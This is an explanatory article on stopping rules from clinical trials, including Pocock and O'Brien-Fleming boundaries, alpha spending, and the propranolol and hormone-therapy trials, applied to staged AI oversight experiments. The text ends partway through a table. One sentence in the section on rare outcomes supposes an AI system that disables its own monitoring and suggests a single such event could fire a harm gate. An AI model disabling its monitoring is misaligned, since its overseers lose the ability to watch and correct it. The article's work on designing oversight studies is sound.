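# Stopping rules from clinical trials, applied to staged AI safety experiments

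## Why an experiment with stopping gates needs rules fixed in advance

A stopping rule is a condition, written down before an experiment starts, that determines whether the experiment continues once some results are in. Medical researchers have relied on such rules for about half a century. A clinical trial may take years, and the people who run it need to know when early results are good or bad enough to end it. Some AI safety research requires similar decisions. It begins in a test environment, where mistakes do little harm, and moves towards real use in steps. Before each step, someone has to judge whether the evidence justifies taking it.

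A software company might want to know whether its engineers catch more mistakes in AI-written code when a second AI system, the assistant, flags suspicious lines for them. Testing this would be an oversight experiment, which is a study of how well people, tools or AI systems catch errors or misconduct in an AI system's work. In stage one, the engineers review code in a test environment, and the researchers have planted a flaw in every piece of it. In stage two, the engineers use the assistant on, say, 2% of the code that the company ships. In stage three, they use it on half.

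A gate follows each stage. It is a condition that the researchers set and tie to an action before they see the data. The experiment passes a pass gate, and the work goes on, only if the gate's condition holds, for example if engineers with the assistant catch more flaws than engineers without it. Otherwise, the experiment misses the gate. A stop gate fires, halting the work, as soon as its condition comes true, for example when a flaw that exposes customer data gets past a reviewer into the live product.

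### Reading a single result

Suppose the researchers randomly assign 400 code changes in stage one, 200 to engineers with the assistant and 200 to engineers without it. The engineers without the assistant catch 120 of their 200 flaws (60%), and those with it catch 140 (70%). Luck could explain at least some of this difference of ten percentage points. Some flaws are harder to spot than others, so even two groups that worked in exactly the same way would differ a little.

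The null hypothesis is that the assistant makes no difference and any difference in results is due to luck. A false positive means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, so a useless assistant moves on to real code. A false negative means failing to reject it when the assistant does help, so the company may drop a tool that works. Alpha is the largest chance of a false positive that the design allows. By convention it is 5%, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 0.5% for new causal claims about AI.

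To judge the ten points, the analyst divides them by their standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if the researchers ran the whole experiment again and again. The result is the z statistic:

$$z = \frac{0.70 - 0.60}{\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}}} = \frac{0.10}{0.047} \approx 2.1$$

If the null hypothesis is true, z is more than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, in only 5% of experiments. A value of 2.1 exceeds that threshold, so at an alpha of 5% the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. At an alpha of 0.5% the threshold is 2.81, and the analyst would not reject it on the same data. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real effect, which here is about 3.5%.

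The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, here a wide range from 0.7 to 19.3 points. Intervals built this way contain the true difference in 95% of experiments. If the company has decided that the assistant is worth its cost only when it adds at least five points, the interval contains both acceptable and unacceptable values, so the result is indeterminate even though it is "statistically significant".

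Power is the chance that the design detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. With 200 changes per group and a true improvement from 60% to 70%, power is about 56%. A company testing an assistant that delivers this improvement would therefore fail the gate almost half the time. Raising power to 90% would require roughly 470 changes per group.

### What repeated looks do to the false-positive rate

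This arithmetic assumes that the analyst examines the data once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. In practice, results arrive in batches and people want to see them. An analysis before the planned end is called an interim analysis, or a look. If the researchers test the difference after every 40 changes per group and stop as soon as z passes 1.96, a false positive can occur at any of five tests instead of just one. Stopping early also makes a lucky streak the final result, even if later data would have canceled it out.

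*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates how often repeated looks at the data produce a false positive in trials of two equally good treatments. The middle column below gives those figures. For comparison, the right-hand column gives a simple calculation of the chance of at least one false positive if every look used entirely new data.

| Looks, each at a nominal 5% level | Chance of a false positive | Chance if every look used new data |
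|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |

The middle column rises more slowly because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so neighbouring looks tend to give the same result. But it keeps rising as looks are added, and with enough of them a false positive becomes almost certain.

People who evaluate AI models have the same problem, and they often check their results far more times than a trial would. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

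Pocock's remedy was to set a stricter significance threshold at every look. If an investigator plans up to ten looks, stopping only for a difference significant at about the 1% level brings the overall risk of a false positive back to roughly 5%. Other designs divide that risk differently between early and late looks, but they all need a plan made in advance.

### Why the plan has to come first

A false-positive rate depends on the whole procedure, including what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. Suppose two teams get identical results from 400 code changes. If one team would have stopped at 400 regardless, and the other would have added 200 more changes if z had fallen short, their false-positive rates differ. Nobody can work out the second team's rate unless the team wrote down its plan in advance. Drug regulators therefore insist on advance rules in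 *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline that the FDA, the American drug regulator, has released for comment.

The second team may be acting in good faith, since researchers who add participants and test again often regard this as a legitimate way to gain power, according to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*. The practice was not rare in medicine either. When Pocock and colleagues surveyed cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results while their trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

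*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) provides a fairly clean test of whether it matters when an analysis is chosen. Eleven language models searched for the best analysis over ten rounds, using experiments from which any real effect had been removed. When the models could search on the complete data, they reported a false positive in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to commit to an analysis before seeing each new batch, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The researchers then ran the analyses from the second condition on the complete data and picked the most significant one each time, which raised the rate to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The protection therefore came from having to choose first, rather than simply from more careful analyses. Unlike in a trial with repeated looks at a growing sample, the models also varied the analysis,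 but a team that may choose its gate after seeing the results has the same freedom.

Early stopping also distorts the estimated size of an effect. With only 50 code changes per group, the standard error in the example is about 9.5 points, so the difference has to reach almost 19 points before z passes 1.96. If the true improvement is ten points, every experiment that stops for success at that look will show nearly double that or more. Statisticians can correct for this, but again only if they know the stopping rule.

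The rules should also specify who sees the interim results. Engineers who hear that the assistant is doing badly may stop reading its warnings, which would itself make the assistant do badly. Pocock advised some secrecy about ongoing results for this reason. Large clinical trials now usually have a data monitoring committee, a group independent of the study team that sees the interim results and advises whether to continue.

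Bayesian statisticians dispute part of this. They start from a prior, a probability for each possible effect before the data, and update it to a posterior as results arrive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes a software package for ending AI evaluations early, cites the principle that the posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. That is a good argument for someone who wants to estimate how well a model performs and who trusts the prior. But a company with a gate also cares how often its procedure will let a useless assistant through, and that does depend on the stopping rule. E20 calls for advance planning under both Bayesian and conventional methods.

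### Four kinds of gate

The gate discussed so far concerns benefit, but monitoring committees watch for more than that. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), also a draft, covers four concerns, each of which translates into a kind of gate.

A benefit gate tests whether there is convincing evidence that the effect is real. Passing it can end a trial early, and in a staged experiment it opens the next stage. The threshold is meant to prevent false positives, so it has to be strict, and the number of looks at the data matters a great deal.

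At a harm gate, missing a real danger is a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. This lower standard leads to more false alarms, and repeated looks at the data add to them, just as they add to false claims of benefit. The agency allows for exceptions. If a treatment seems to be working, a committee may want to measure a possible side effect more precisely before giving up the treatment.

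A futility gate ends work that has become unlikely to succeed. This saves money and, in medicine, spares patients a drug that probably does nothing. The risk is a false negative, because bad luck in the first hundred code changes can cause a good assistant to be rejected. Each extra futility check gives a useful assistant another chance to fail, without making a useless one more likely to pass.

The fourth kind of gate concerns data quality. Committees check dropout rates, missing records, protocol breaches, and whether local doctors and central reviewers agree on how to classify events. In the code experiment, the equivalents would be engineers who switch the assistant off, lost logs, and graders who disagree about whether a reviewer found the planted flaw. This gate guards against bias, which can push the result in either direction. A larger sample makes a biased result look more precise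 without removing the bias.

### Patients and AI runs

The statistics above come from medicine, and AI oversight experiments differ from clinical trials in at least four ways that affect the choice of stopping rule.

AI experiments can produce results much faster than cancer trials. Pocock noted that outcomes in cancer trials can take months or years to observe, and the trials in the survey needed a median of more than four years just to recruit the planned number of patients. A run of an AI system on a coding task may finish within hours. This makes gates more useful, because the results are in before the next batch has to start. But it also makes it easy to look at the results often, and a team that checks them every morning will, within a month, have looked enough times to reach the high false-positive rates in Pocock's table. The speed advantage shrinks in the later stages, because a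 flaw in shipped code may take weeks to surface.

Runs of one model also resemble each other more than patients do. The usual formulas assume that observations are independent. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, which applies Pocock's design to AI benchmarks. Suppose the 400 code changes are really ten attempts at each of 40 programming tasks, all attempts at a task are in the same group, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 changes then carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the z statistic drops from 2.1 to 1.1, well short of the gate the assistant seemed to pass.

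A drug's chemical formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can replace an AI system halfway through a study. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI access changes human performance. The interviewees reported problems including models that changed during the study and control groups that could easily get AI tools they were not supposed to use. Researchers can keep the model version fixed, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises, so that model changes don't distort the comparison. However, they may then have a sound result about a system that the company no longer runs.

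Finally, the worst outcomes are rare, so averages and z statistics are of little help. If none of 400 code changes leads to a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence, or about 750 disasters in 100,000 changes. In medicine, certain reactions, such as a sudden collapse in white blood cells, are so distinctive that the FDA accepts that a single case can be enough to establish the cause. An AI system that disables its own monitoring might deserve the same treatment, and a harm gate could fire on one such event. For flaws that human programmers also produce, one case proves little, so the researchers need to compare rates.

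Because of these differences, anyone planning a staged oversight experiment has to work out which clinical tools still work when the subjects are AI runs and the people who check them. They also have to decide what to do if a result is inconclusive, or if it triggers or misses a gate by a very small margin.

In 1978, Pocock worked through a real trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, as though the organisers had planned five looks at the data. At the third look, tumours had shrunk in 17 of 36 patients on one combination and 18 of 40 on the other, practically a tie. By the fifth, the counts were 31 of 59 and 23 of 67, with a p-value below 0.05. That difference would have been significant if only one test had been planned, but with five looks the p-value had to be below 0.0158, and it was not. Pocock called the apparent advantage "interesting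 but inconclusive" and looked to further data on how long the responses lasted and how long the patients lived to clarify it.

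## The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial: thresholds for stopping early

Pocock applied the stricter threshold to the lymphoma results in hindsight, but the committee monitoring the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial had to use such a threshold while the trial was still running. The trial compared propranolol, a drug that blocks adrenaline's effects on the heart, with a placebo in people who had recently had a heart attack. Earlier trials of similar drugs were largely inconclusive, partly because some of them were too small.

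### Six looks at propranolol

*Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, who worked on the trial, describes its design. The investigators planned to enrol 4,020 patients aged 30 to 69, 5 to 21 days after a heart attack, and to count deaths from any cause. With alpha at 5%, they wanted 90% power to detect a fall in three-year mortality from 18% to about 13%. They expected some patients to stop taking propranolol and others to start a similar drug while on placebo, which would narrow the difference to 17.5% on placebo against 13.75% on propranolol. They enrolled 3,837 patients, which reduced power by about one percentage point.

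The data monitoring committee planned seven looks at the data, roughly one every six months from May 1979 to June 1982. This made the trial a group sequential design, which has a few planned looks, each with its own threshold for stopping. The committee considered Pocock's thresholds but chose those of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, which start very strict and relax as the data build up. The method was so new that the study team worked from an advance copy of their paper, as DeMets and Lan (1994) recall in *Interim Analysis*.

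The committee's test statistic compared deaths in the two groups over time and worked like a z statistic. By the second look, in October 1979, it had passed 1.96. The threshold for stopping at that look was about 3.9, so the trial went on.

At the fifth look, in April 1981, the statistic was 2.34, just below the threshold of 2.44 for stopping early. That month, a Norwegian trial of timolol, a related drug, reported that deaths had fallen from 16.2% to 10.4%. The committee still recommended continuing, because other trials of such drugs had disagreed and the long-term effects were unknown. Every patient was by then at least six months past the heart attack, and nobody had shown that starting treatment so late would help, so the committee saw no ethical objection to leaving the placebo group without the drug. It did advise telling the investigators about the timolol results.

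At the sixth look, in October 1981, the statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23. Over an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8% of the placebo group.

The committee's vote was close, even though the results had clearly crossed the stopping threshold. Some of the arguments for continuing had nothing to do with the threshold. Doctors would prescribe propranolol indefinitely, yet very few patients had completed four years, and a trial that stopped early might persuade fewer doctors. But nine more months would have added little precision to the two-year results and only a modest amount to the three-year results. Patients had also been promised in the consent form that the study would stop as soon as the drug proved beneficial. The committee recommended stopping, and the sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), agreed.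 The institute's summary, *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)*, recommends propranolol for at least three years after a heart attack, about the length of time the data covered.

### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose that the data arrive in $K$ equal batches, with a look after each. Let $X_j$ be the z statistic from batch $j$ alone. If the treatment does nothing, the $X_j$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The z statistic for all the data up to look $k$ is

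$$Z_k = \frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

A set of thresholds, one per look, is called a boundary. The statistician has to choose the thresholds $c_1, \dots, c_K$ so that, when the treatment does nothing, the chance that $Z_k$ passes $c_k$ in either direction at one or more looks is alpha.

Pocock used the same threshold $c$ at every look. With two looks, the trial gets through without a false positive if $Z_1$ lies between $-c$ and $c$ and $Z_2$ does too. If the first batch gave the value $x$, the second condition means that $X_2$ must fall between $-\sqrt{2}c - x$ and $\sqrt{2}c - x$. Averaging over all the values of $x$ that let the trial continue gives

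$$\int_{-c}^{c} \left[\Phi(\sqrt{2}c - x) - \Phi(-\sqrt{2}c - x)\right]\varphi(x)\,dx = 0.95$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The solution is $c = 2.178$. Each further look adds another integral of the same kind, which a computer can solve in sequence, and for five looks the answer is 2.413. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), whose *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* tabulates these values, see the practical problem at the last look. A final z of 2.3 fails, as the lymphoma result did. Pocock, they add, now cautions against the procedure.

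O'Brien and Fleming put the constant threshold on the running total $X_1 + \dots + X_k$ instead of on its standardised version. If the trial stops whenever that total passes $C\sqrt{K}$, the threshold for the z statistic is

$$c_k = C\sqrt{K/k}$$

For five looks, $C$ is 2.040, so the first threshold is $2.040 \times \sqrt{5} = 4.56$ and the last is 2.04. For seven looks, $C$ is 2.063, which gives the propranolol trial's thresholds of 2.44 at the fifth look and 2.23 at the sixth.

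If the treatment has no effect on the remaining data, the running total is equally likely to rise or fall, so a trial that has just reached this boundary has an even chance of ending above it. The propranolol trial was well past that point in October 1981. If its looks had been equally spaced, it would have had about a 93% chance of ending above the boundary even if the drug had stopped working that day. The committee made a more careful calculation of the same kind and found that the conclusion was unlikely to change.

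The third rule, from John Haybittle and later Richard Peto, needs no integrals. It requires a z of 3 to stop at any interim look and the usual 1.96 at the end. The false-positive rate rises slightly, to 5.25% with four looks. Anderson, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* that lowering the final p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0474 brings it back to 5%.

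Because the threshold drops suddenly at the final look, a trial can succeed after its evidence weakens. Proschan and colleagues illustrate this with a five-look trial. At the fourth look z is 2.8, too low to stop. The last batch of data then goes against the treatment, with a z of −1 on its own. The combined statistic falls to 2.06, but the trial succeeds because the final threshold is only 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is the steepest one that prevents this, because its threshold for the running total never falls.

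| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Increase in maximum sample size (90% power) | | 21% | 3% | none, or at most about 2% with a corrected final threshold |

The software company that needed 470 code changes per group for 90% power would have to plan for up to about 570 per group with Pocock's boundary, or 485 with O'Brien and Fleming's. These are maximum sizes, and experiments stop early more often with Pocock's boundary. In a two-look design with 85% power, Pocock's boundary raises the maximum by about a tenth, but if the hoped-for effect is real, the experiment uses on average only about 82% as much data as a single-look design. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary,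 the average is about 88%.

The choice of boundary can decide a close case. With 200 changes per group, the company's final z was 2.1. If the researchers had looked five times, that result would have passed O'Brien and Fleming's threshold but missed Pocock's. In the propranolol trial, Pocock's threshold for seven looks, 2.485, would have led to the same decisions in April and October 1981. Under the Haybittle-Peto rule, a z of 2.82 would not have been enough, and the trial would have continued to its planned end. All three rules are defensible, so the team has to choose one before it sees the data.

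### Looks that nobody planned

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary assumed an equal number of deaths between meetings, but the propranolol committee met on scheduled dates, so the number varied. Simulations showed that this variation did little harm to the boundary's performance. After the trial, critics also asked what would have happened if the committee had wanted an extra meeting, which led Gordon Lan and David DeMets to develop a more flexible method, the alpha-spending function.

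The method replaces the look number with the information fraction $t$, the share of the planned statistical information collected so far. When the outcome is a proportion and the observations are independent, $t$ is simply the share of the planned sample. In a survival trial it is roughly the share of the expected deaths. The team chooses a function $\alpha(t)$ that rises from 0 at the start to the full alpha at $t = 1$. At each look, it sets the threshold so that the total chance of a false positive up to that point equals $\alpha(t)$. DeMets and Lan give the two usual functions, which imitate the two older boundaries:

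$$\text{O'Brien-Fleming type:} \quad \alpha(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

$$\text{Pocock type:} \quad \alpha(t) = \alpha \ln\left(1 + (e-1)\,t\right)$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The first formula assumes that a running total is checked continuously against one constant threshold. Once the total has touched the threshold, it is as likely to finish above it as below, so the chance of having touched it by time $t$ is twice the chance of being above it at time $t$. The second formula is a curve chosen to approximate Pocock's boundary, which has no exact equivalent because it would spend all of its alpha at the very beginning if the total were checked continuously.

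Suppose the company plans 200 code changes per group, with interim analyses after 40 and 120 and a final analysis at 200. The gate tests only for benefit, so the company uses a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. It chooses the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, for which $z_{\alpha/2}$ is then 2.241.

The first look, at $t = 0.2$, spends about 0.00005%, and the threshold is 4.88. The supplier then announces that it will withdraw the assistant's model within days, so the team wants its second look now, at 100 changes per group ($t = 0.5$). The function allows a total of 0.15% by that point. The first look spent almost none of that, so the threshold is the z value with 0.15% of the normal curve above it, which is 2.96. At 120 changes per group, it would have been about 2.67.

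At the second look, the engineers with the assistant have caught 72 of 100 flaws and those without it have caught 55, which gives a z of 2.5. The experiment does not pass early, and it will need a z of at least 1.97 at the final look. With the Pocock-type function, the thresholds for the three looks would have been 2.44, 2.33 and 2.23, so the same result would have passed.

In this example, the reason for the extra look is unrelated to the results, as the method assumes. A committee might also add a look because z is getting close to the threshold, but this has little effect on the false-positive rate. Lan and DeMets doubled the number of remaining looks whenever z came within 20% of the threshold, and the rate hardly changed. Proschan and two colleagues deliberately timed the looks to raise the rate as much as possible. With the usual functions, they could raise it by only about a tenth,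 for example from 5% to 5.5%.

The team still has to fix the function and the total amount of information in advance. *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of PANDA's online guide to adaptive trials, describes a COVID-19 trial of the drug sabizabulin in which changing the total loosened the threshold for stopping. The company planned to enrol 300 patients and run an interim analysis after 150. Ten days before that analysis, with 198 patients already enrolled, it cut the total to 210. This raised the information fraction from 50% to 71% and the p-value needed to stop from 0.003 to 0.016. The trial met the new threshold and stopped. The FDA then raised doubts about the evidence, including the small sample and the high death rate on placebo.

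Sometimes nobody can know the total number of events, as with serious flaws that surface in shipped code. A team can then spend alpha by calendar time. At a look a third of the way through the schedule, it spends the amount for $t = 1/3$, however many flaws have turned up. Proschan and colleagues work through a trial of this kind, whose organisers expected 100 deaths and had 60 after a third of the time. The observed counts still enter the calculation because they determine how strongly the results of successive looks depend on one another.

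### Correcting the estimate after an early stop

Experiments that stop early exaggerate the effect on average, whichever of these boundaries is used. Suppose a design has looks at 100 and 200 code changes per group, Pocock's threshold of 2.178 and a true improvement of ten percentage points. At the first look, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the experiment stops only if the observed difference is at least 14.6 points. About a quarter of experiments stop there, and their average estimate is 18.6 points. The rest average 8.6 points at the second look, because the experiments with the highest early results are no longer among them. The average over all experiments is 11.1 points, only slightly above the true improvement.

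A stricter first threshold makes early stops rarer, but the experiments that do stop early exaggerate the effect more. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, only about one experiment in ten would stop at the first look, and the estimates from those experiments would average 22 points.

Statisticians have several corrections, and a common one starts by ranking every possible result by strength of evidence. An earlier stop for benefit ranks above a later one, and at the same look a larger z ranks higher. The adjusted estimate is the true effect that would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs between the effects that would produce such a result 2.5% and 97.5% of the time. If the experiment above continues to its second look and finds a difference of 12 points, the adjusted estimate is about 11.2.

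This correction has no effect when an experiment stops at its first look. No result could have stopped it earlier, so the ranking leaves the estimate unchanged. PANDA describes MAPAC, a trial of mistletoe extract in pancreatic cancer, whose organisers planned for 428 patients and stopped at the first look, after 220. They had hoped to cut the death rate by a little under 30%. The estimate from this method was a cut of 51%, with no reduction to account for stopping early.

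Another approach is to find the true effect at which the design's average estimate would equal the observed one. This does change a first-look result, but only from 18.6 points to 17.4, still far above the true ten. Both methods correct for the design's average behaviour, but they don't show whether luck inflated a particular result. A company that needs to know the size of an improvement, and not just its direction, has to collect more data after the gate opens.

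The problem was probably mild in the propranolol trial, since the committee stopped the trial at the sixth of seven looks. The observed reduction in deaths was 26.5%, compared with the roughly 21% that the investigators had planned for.

Under the FDA's draft E20 guideline, sponsors should plan adjusted estimates and intervals before the trial. After an early stop, they should also report two sets of results, one from the analysis that led to the stop and one that includes the data that came in while analysts were preparing it. An AI team can easily do the same with runs that were in progress when the gate opened. If the effect shrinks noticeably once those runs are included, the team should find out why.

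### Information from repeated AI runs

Information, in the technical sense, is the inverse of the variance of the estimated effect. For independent observations it grows in step with their number, but repeated runs on the same task add less. With $m$ tasks, $r$ attempts at each and a correlation of $\rho$ between attempts at the same task, the data are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (r-1)\,\rho}$$

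independent observations. This is the formula behind the earlier example, in which ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, with a correlation of 0.3, were worth only 108.

Suppose a team plans for 400 independent changes and then collects these 400 runs. It ends with an information fraction of 27% instead of 100%, where the O'Brien-Fleming-type threshold for an interim look is about 4.2. If the budget has run out, the team can declare this the final look and spend the rest of its alpha, which keeps the false-positive rate under control. But its power to detect an improvement from 60% to 70% is about 19%, compared with 56% if the changes had been independent.

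A team that allows for the correlation when it plans the experiment faces a different question, which is the order of the runs. If it finishes all ten attempts at one task before starting the next, half the runs give half the information, and the usual thresholds apply. If it goes through all 40 tasks once, then a second time and so on, the information arrives early:

| Attempts at each task | Share of runs | Equivalent independent changes | Information fraction |
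|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 62 | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 91 | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 108 | 100% |

In this order, the second half of the runs supplies only 16% of the information. No number of attempts at these 40 tasks can provide more information than 133 independent changes, so money buys far more information when spent on new tasks than on repeats.

A team usually doesn't know the correlation at the start, but it can estimate it from a pilot and update the estimate as results come in, much as a survival trial updates its expected number of deaths. The team can also plan to finish when the standard error reaches a chosen value, however many runs that takes. DeMets and Lan report that the spending function also works for repeated measurements on the same patients, as long as the calculation uses the actual correlation between successive test statistics.

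### When an early stop saves little

Early stopping is worthwhile when it saves something scarce. Because the propranolol trial stopped nine months early, patients on placebo did not have to wait those months to learn that the drug worked. A stage-one experiment in a test environment may take two days and some computing time, so stopping it halfway saves one day. Interim analyses may still be worthwhile if expert reviewers' time is scarce. Otherwise, a single analysis at the planned size is simpler and avoids having to correct for bias from early stopping.

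The draft E20 guideline warns that designs with interim decisions may not be a good choice when participants join quickly compared with the time it takes to measure their outcomes, or when the data reach the analysts too slowly. The later stages of an oversight experiment can easily have the first problem. Suppose the company ships code with the assistant's help for eight weeks, and a flaw takes six weeks to surface. Half of the outcomes are known in week ten, when all the code in the experiment has already shipped. Stopping then would shorten the wait for results by four weeks but would not protect any customers. For early stopping to protect customers, the company would have to ship more slowly or pause between batches.

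DeMets and Lan suggest four or five looks, with two before half of the information is in, to catch major problems or an unexpectedly large benefit, and the rest at equal intervals after that. That seems about right for most oversight experiments, although a gate for benefit that opens early leaves less data about harm. If the company's assistant passes at the second of five looks, after 160 code changes and no disasters, the true disaster rate could still be as high as 1.9% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.75% after all 400 changes with no disasters. Under the E20 draft, sponsors should time their looks so that enough safety data exist when a trial stops. A company that worries about rare failures could use its first looks only to check for harm and open the benefit gate later.

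## The Women's Health Initiative: a harm gate that fired narrowly

Two decades after the propranolol trial, David DeMets sat on a monitoring committee that had to decide whether to stop a trial for harm. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research programme on the health of older women, was testing whether hormone pills prevent heart disease after the menopause. In observational studies, women who chose to take hormones had 40% to 50% less heart disease than women who did not, so doctors had reason to expect a benefit. In May 2002, the committee recommended stopping the trial of oestrogen plus progestin, mainly because of an increase in breast cancer.

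The trial enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, as Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues (2002) report in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*. Of these, 8,506 received a daily hormone pill and 8,102 a placebo. The investigators had planned to follow them for an average of 8.5 years but stopped after 5.2. Heart disease was the main outcome, and breast cancer was the main safety outcome.

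### A stopping plan for eight diseases

Hormones might prevent some diseases and cause others, so the committee could not rely on a single boundary. Before settling the rules, the trial's statisticians gave the members invented interim results and asked whether they would stop, continue or remain undecided. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the answers became thresholds. The plan had 15 looks at the data, six months apart, and used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, which is strictest early on.

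The plan allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit for heart disease, but a 5% chance of wrongly declaring harm from breast cancer. At the tenth look, this set the z thresholds at 2.68 for benefit and −2.32 for harm. The looser limit makes real harm easier to detect. If the true harm were large enough to give an average z of −2.68 at that look, the trial would detect it half the time with a threshold of −2.68 and about 64% of the time with a threshold of −2.32.

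The extra false alarms can end a useful trial and deprive future patients of a good drug. Anderson and colleagues justify this risk by the duty to protect volunteers, which weighs heavily in a prevention trial because the participants are mostly healthy. A patient with advanced cancer may accept serious side effects for a chance of living longer, but a healthy woman taking a pill to prevent a heart attack has less to gain.

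The committee also monitored seven other outcomes for harm, including stroke, blood clots in the lungs and deaths from other causes. With that many outcomes, one may look bad by chance. The statisticians therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of outcomes. This lowered the rate for each outcome from 5% to about 0.7% and moved the threshold at the tenth look to −3.25.

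Even after a result crossed one of these thresholds, the plan required a global index of benefits and harms to point towards harm as well, with a z below −1. The index counted the first of the eight monitored outcomes that each woman had. It was meant to keep the trial from stopping over one disease while the pills were preventing others. If hormones had no overall effect, z would still fall below −1 at any single look about 16% of the time, so a value that low was weak evidence by itself.

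The statisticians considered weighting each disease by its severity but could not find weights they were happy with, so they counted only serious conditions and treated them equally. The software company would face the same choice if its assistant helped engineers catch security flaws but made them miss flaws that crash the product. Whatever index it chooses, it has to decide in advance which flaws to count.

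### The tenth look

The first surprise was that, by early 2000, the hormone group had more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots than the placebo group. The global index had passed its threshold for harm. No single disease had passed its own threshold, so the trial continued, but the committee arranged for participants to be told of the early risks in 2000 and again in 2001. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, recall that the committee spent several years deliberating about this unexpected harm.

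In April 2002, the statisticians analysed the data collected up to the end of February. They calculated weighted and unweighted forms of each statistic, and the plan used the weighted form for its thresholds.

| Outcome | Threshold for harm | Weighted z | Unweighted z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −2.32 | −3.19 | −2.05 |
| Heart disease | −3.25 | −1.23 | −2.09 |
| Stroke | −3.25 | −2.33 | −2.41 |
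| Blood clots in the lungs | −3.25 | −2.17 | −3.23 |
| Global index | −1.00 | −1.62 | −2.38 |

The breast cancer statistic had crossed its threshold, and the global index supported a finding of harm. The committee's next meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians added two more months of data. The statistic weakened to −2.92 but stayed beyond the threshold. On 31 May, the committee unanimously recommended stopping. The director of the NHLBI, which sponsored this trial as well, attended the meeting and agreed.

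So the gate did not fire narrowly by its own criterion, but the figures that most readers saw made the result look narrow. The published hazard ratio, which compares the rates of new cases in the two groups, was 1.26. Its ordinary 95% interval ran from 1.00, meaning no difference, to 1.59. An interval adjusted for repeated looks and multiple outcomes ran from 0.83 to 1.92.

### How the gate and the interval could disagree

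Most of the disagreement comes from the weighting. The trial's designers expected the pills to take up to ten years to reach their full effect on cancer, so they assumed that any early difference was probably luck. The weight given to a breast cancer case rose steadily from zero when a woman joined the trial to one after ten years. In simplified form, the test is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(E_i - O_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,V_i}}$$

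where $O_i$ is the number of cases in the hormone group in year $i$, $E_i$ is the number expected there if hormones make no difference, $V_i$ is the variance of that number and $w_i$ is the weight. The unweighted test sets every $w_i$ to one.

The yearly counts from Rossouw and colleagues show why this mattered. The weights in the last column are approximate.

| Year in the trial | Cases on hormones | Cases on placebo | Ratio of rates | Weight |
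|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 17 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 26 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 28 | 23 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 34 | 12 | 2.64 | 0.45 |
| 6 and later | 27 | 20 | 1.12 | 0.60 |

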